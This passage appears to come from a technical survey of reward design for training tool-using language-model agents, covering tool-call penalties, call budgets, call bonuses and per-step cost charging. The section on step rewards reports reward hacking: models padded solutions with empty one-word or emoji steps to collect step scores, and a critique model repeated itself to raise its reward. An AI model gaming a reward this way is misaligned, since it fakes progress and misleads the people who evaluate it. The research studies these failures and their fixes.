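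A 7B model averaged about 54 percent on nine benchmarks when trained with GRPO and 58 percent with EAPO, while tool calls fell from 1.8 to 1.5 per question. The entire drop came from questions that required search, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still made about one call per problem on GSM8K, although Chen and colleagues had criticized models that run programs for elementary arithmetic when they introduced EAPO.

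Removing the difficulty-adjusted penalty raised searches on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and the answers got slightly worse. So a well-timed penalty can reduce searches without hurting accuracy, but these experiments don't show that an early penalty causes collapse.

### A call budget fixed before training

*CARE-PO* reports a clearer case of collapse. Its team trained Qwen3.5 models to answer questions using four tools, which searched, read web pages, ran Python and opened files. When they trained the 27B model with their own implementation of OTC-PO, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. In a longer run it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse.

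The team had first looked for waste in 221 trajectories from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require many steps and several kinds of tools. Using a judge model, they found that 82.8 percent of the trajectories contained at least one tool call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another. Those trajectories averaged 5.7 such calls.

Calls that returned nothing new were the most common kind of waste, appearing in 91 percent of the wasteful trajectories, but they were also the least harmful. Of the trajectories with such calls, 42 percent ended in a wrong answer, compared with 68 percent of those with repeated calls and 74 percent of those in which the agent ignored useful clues. In one trajectory, a link to the table the agent needed appeared in the results of six different calls, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls.

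These findings shaped the reward. Before training, a judge model cuts a known successful trajectory for each task down to its essential steps. Once a second check confirms that the shorter plan would work, the number of remaining steps becomes the task's call budget. The judge also lists the evidence those steps must find. The budget stays fixed during training, unlike OTC-PO's target.

The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

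$$R=\big(c+(1-c)\,b\,E\big)\cdot\big(1+0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big),\qquad u=\frac{S}{B}+(1-E)$$

In the first factor, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *E* is the share of the listed evidence the agent found, and *b* is a partial credit of at most 0.30. The cost *u* depends on the number of calls *S*, with exact repeats counted twice, relative to the budget *B*, plus a penalty for missing evidence. Because tanh varies smoothly between −1 and 1, efficiency can raise or lower the reward by at most half. A wrong answer always earns less than 0.45, and a correct one always earns more than 0.50.

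These are the rewards for a task with a budget of four calls, with γ at 1:

| Attempt | Evidence found | *u* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | All | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls | All | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 different calls | All | 2 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 8 calls, 4 of them repeats | All | 3 | 0.52 |
| Correct, no calls | None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls | None | 1 | 0 |

A correct guess made without any calls gets the same reward as a correct answer that uses the whole budget, and a smaller reward than an efficient search. Under OTC-PO's formula, the guess would get the highest reward in its group.

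CARE-PO also adds the known successful trajectory to each group of eight attempts. When all eight fail without calling a tool, GRPO would otherwise have no training signal. If the added trajectory made ten different calls on the four-call budget, it earns 0.55. Its advantage is then +2.83 and each failed attempt gets −0.35, which pushes the model back towards using tools. When the model's own attempts do better than the added trajectory, CARE-PO sets that trajectory's negative advantage to zero so that training doesn't push the model away from it.

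γ sets the penalty for each call. During training, a tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, and the penalty is 2.25 times as large at low effort. After training, the user can choose either effort level. The table shows the share of GAIA questions answered correctly, with the average number of calls in brackets. The OTC-PO result for the 27B model is from before its collapse.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
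|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the trained model was more accurate than the original and made fewer calls. In the sixth, the 9B model at low effort, calls fell by 59 percent with almost no change in accuracy. More than half of that reduction came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, and nearly all of those attempts had failed. The judge rated about a fifth of the removed calls as necessary.

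The 9B model became less accurate on each of four other sets of questions, most of which needed only two facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of these sets, its accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 63.2 percent at low effort and to 70.4 percent at high effort. The 4B and 27B models showed no significant loss. The 9B model had cut its calls the most, to less than a quarter of their original number at low effort.

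The choice of training tasks may have contributed to the 9B model's losses. The team used only tasks whose known trajectory had at least twice as many calls as the budget allowed, so the model was never trained on tasks with few calls to cut.

CARE-PO avoided collapse at every size, but the team didn't test the fixed budget and the added trajectory separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Both require a successful trajectory for every training task, and a developer starting with a new kind of task may have none.

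### Rewards for steps that add nothing

Rewarding steps can fail in the opposite direction. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with PPO. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. For another, they added a score for every step from a second model trained to judge whether the solution was correct so far.

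The original model solved 24.9 percent of the test problems. With the success-only reward it solved 30.6 percent. With step scores added it solved 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data, and it got worse later.

The model had learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji, but each scored between 0.12 and 0.20 and so increased the total, which reached 146. In the team's main setup, a correct answer earned 5, so six empty steps at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem.

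Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so no step can add to the total. Delta rewards each step by its own score minus the next step's score. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as the marginal costs of a plan do, and only the first step's score remains. The final step gets no step reward because the answer check already covers it.

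Suppose three steps score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and after the first the model inserts an empty step that scores 0.95. The table leaves out the final step, which adds the same amount to both columns.

| Reward for steps | Without the empty step | With the empty step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.30 | 3.25 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.85 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With both repairs, the model solved 31.4 percent of the problems, less than one percentage point more than it solved with the success-only reward. The repairs removed the damage, but the step scores then added little beyond a check of the final answer.

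Repetition has remained a problem in later work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques of other models' answers learned to repeat the same critique. Its step reward rose while its reward for correct judgements fell. The team then told the judge to check for repeated arguments. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics and prevents it by tying each step's reward closely to the final result. HiPRAG, for a similar reason, gives its bonus only for correct answers.

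Step-level rewards can also lead a model to write too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), subtracting an average step score from every step penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. A developer who counts steps therefore has to check that splitting or merging them doesn't change the reward.

*Cliff* (2026) gives a condition for safely rewarding the sound part of a failed solution. In its experiments, correct solutions were about 30 percent of the maximum length. A long failed solution could therefore collect more total credit than a short correct one unless each of its sound tokens earned less than about 30 percent as much as a token in a correct solution. The team set this credit to zero in its main experiments.

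### Bonuses for making more calls

An empty step in a written solution uses a few tokens, but an empty tool call may also cost money. Some developers have still rewarded tool calls because their models made too few to learn from.

Qin and colleagues trained a 32B model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Its first programs often failed because they lacked an import, had a wrongly indented line or never printed the result. Under a success-only reward, the model soon stopped writing programs and reasoned in words. A constant bonus for each Python call fixed this at first, but the model then made so many calls that it reached its length limit before answering, and its accuracy fell.

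Their method, SPEAR, limits the bonus and phases it out:

$$\text{bonus}=\mu\cdot\min(1,\ 0.1\,n),\qquad \mu=\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{200}\Big)$$

The bonus grows with the number of valid calls *n* up to ten, and its weight μ falls from 1 at the start of training to 0 at step 200. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Even at the start, a wrong answer after ten calls totals 0, less than the 1 for a correct answer without any calls.

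SPEAR also trains the model again on its own past successes. Adding the call bonus to this replay raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 56.9 to 60.1 percent. But on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, adding the bonus lowered the success rate of a 7B model trained with GRPO from 90.6 to 85.2 percent.

A model can keep making the extra calls after the bonus ends. On factual questions, a 7B model trained with SPEAR made about 14.5 calls per question and was only about two points more accurate on average than Search-R1. Qin and colleagues attribute the many calls to the encouragement the model received early in training. Once the bonus reaches zero, the reward depends almost entirely on success, so it does little to remove the extra calls.

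Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, had a different reason to encourage calls. Their agent uses a search engine that can miss a document when a query uses another version of a name, so a sensible first search may fail. The agent has to try other wordings, and a reward for the answer alone gives it little reason to continue. Their bonus is

$$\min(0.005\,n,\ 0.15)\cdot R_{\text{answer}}$$

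where *R*<sub>answer</sub> is 0.9 for a fully correct answer and less for a partly correct one. A wrong answer gets no bonus. Each call adds at most 0.0045, and calls after the thirtieth add nothing. Each piece of repeated content that the program detects costs 0.05, more than ten calls can earn. The bonus also can't lift a worse answer above a better one, because a mostly correct answer with 30 calls earns 0.78.

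Nong and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is fully correct, half with ten calls and half with twenty, the rewards differ by only 0.045 but the advantages are again −1 and +1. Normalisation can turn a tiny bonus into a strong incentive to make more calls, just as it can enlarge a tiny penalty. The cap on the bonus limits how far this incentive extends.

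The 9B model that Nong and colleagues trained was more accurate than the original on three search benchmarks. The largest gain was on XBench, from 51.1 to 59.8 percent. In their analysis of its searches, the model averaged 54.9 calls, well past the point where the bonus stops. The high number of calls is probably due in large part to another part of the method, which removes old search results from the model's context. A version trained with the same bonus but without that removal averaged 29.5 calls. They didn't train a version without the bonus, so the bonus's own effect on accuracy and the number of calls is unknown.

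### Saving on one step and paying more later

A reward for each step can also mislead a planner if it counts only the cost of the next action. Suppose a user asks four questions about a long scanned report. The planner can have an image model reread the pages for each question at a cost of 0.12, or it can build a searchable index for 0.30 and then look up each answer for 0.02. Both approaches give correct answers. Indexing costs less in total, 0.38 compared with 0.48, but the reward favors rereading because its first step costs less.

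| | Reread each time | Build an index first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first action | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Cost of the remaining actions | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Total cost | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A planner that compares only the first row rereads the pages. It faces the same comparison at the second question and rereads them again, so it never builds the index. By the third question, with two left, building the index would no longer save anything, because rereading costs less for the rest of the task (0.24 against 0.34).

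The return from the first decision includes all later costs. It is −0.48 for rereading and −0.38 for the index, so training favors the index. A single charge at the end gives the same result. Charging each tool as it runs is therefore safe as long as training uses the full return, which MONA does not.

The full return doesn't help if the charges are wrong. CATP-LLM's rule, as printed, counts early costs repeatedly. Under it, the charges add up to 1.68 for rereading and 2.08 for the index, so rereading scores better even though it is the more expensive plan.

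Token use creates a similar problem, because a call can lead the model to process many more tokens than the call itself contains. *CARE-PO* points out that the result of a call usually stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. Before training, the 9B model received about 13,000 tokens of tool results per GAIA question but processed about 104,000 tokens of context in total. After training, the total at low effort fell to about 35,000. A penalty that covers only the call itself misses most of this processing, while a return based on all the tokens processed includes it.

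Even with correct charges, the planner has to learn to use what it pays for. Early in training, it might build the index and then reread the pages anyway, at a total cost of 0.78. If it uses the index for all four questions in a share *q* of its attempts and ignores it in the rest, building the index costs less on average only when

$$0.30+0.08\,q+0.48\,(1-q)<0.48,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>0.75$$

Below that level, building the index is a bad choice for the planner as it currently behaves, and the full return correctly reflects this. Training may then make the planner stop building indexes before it has learned to use them.
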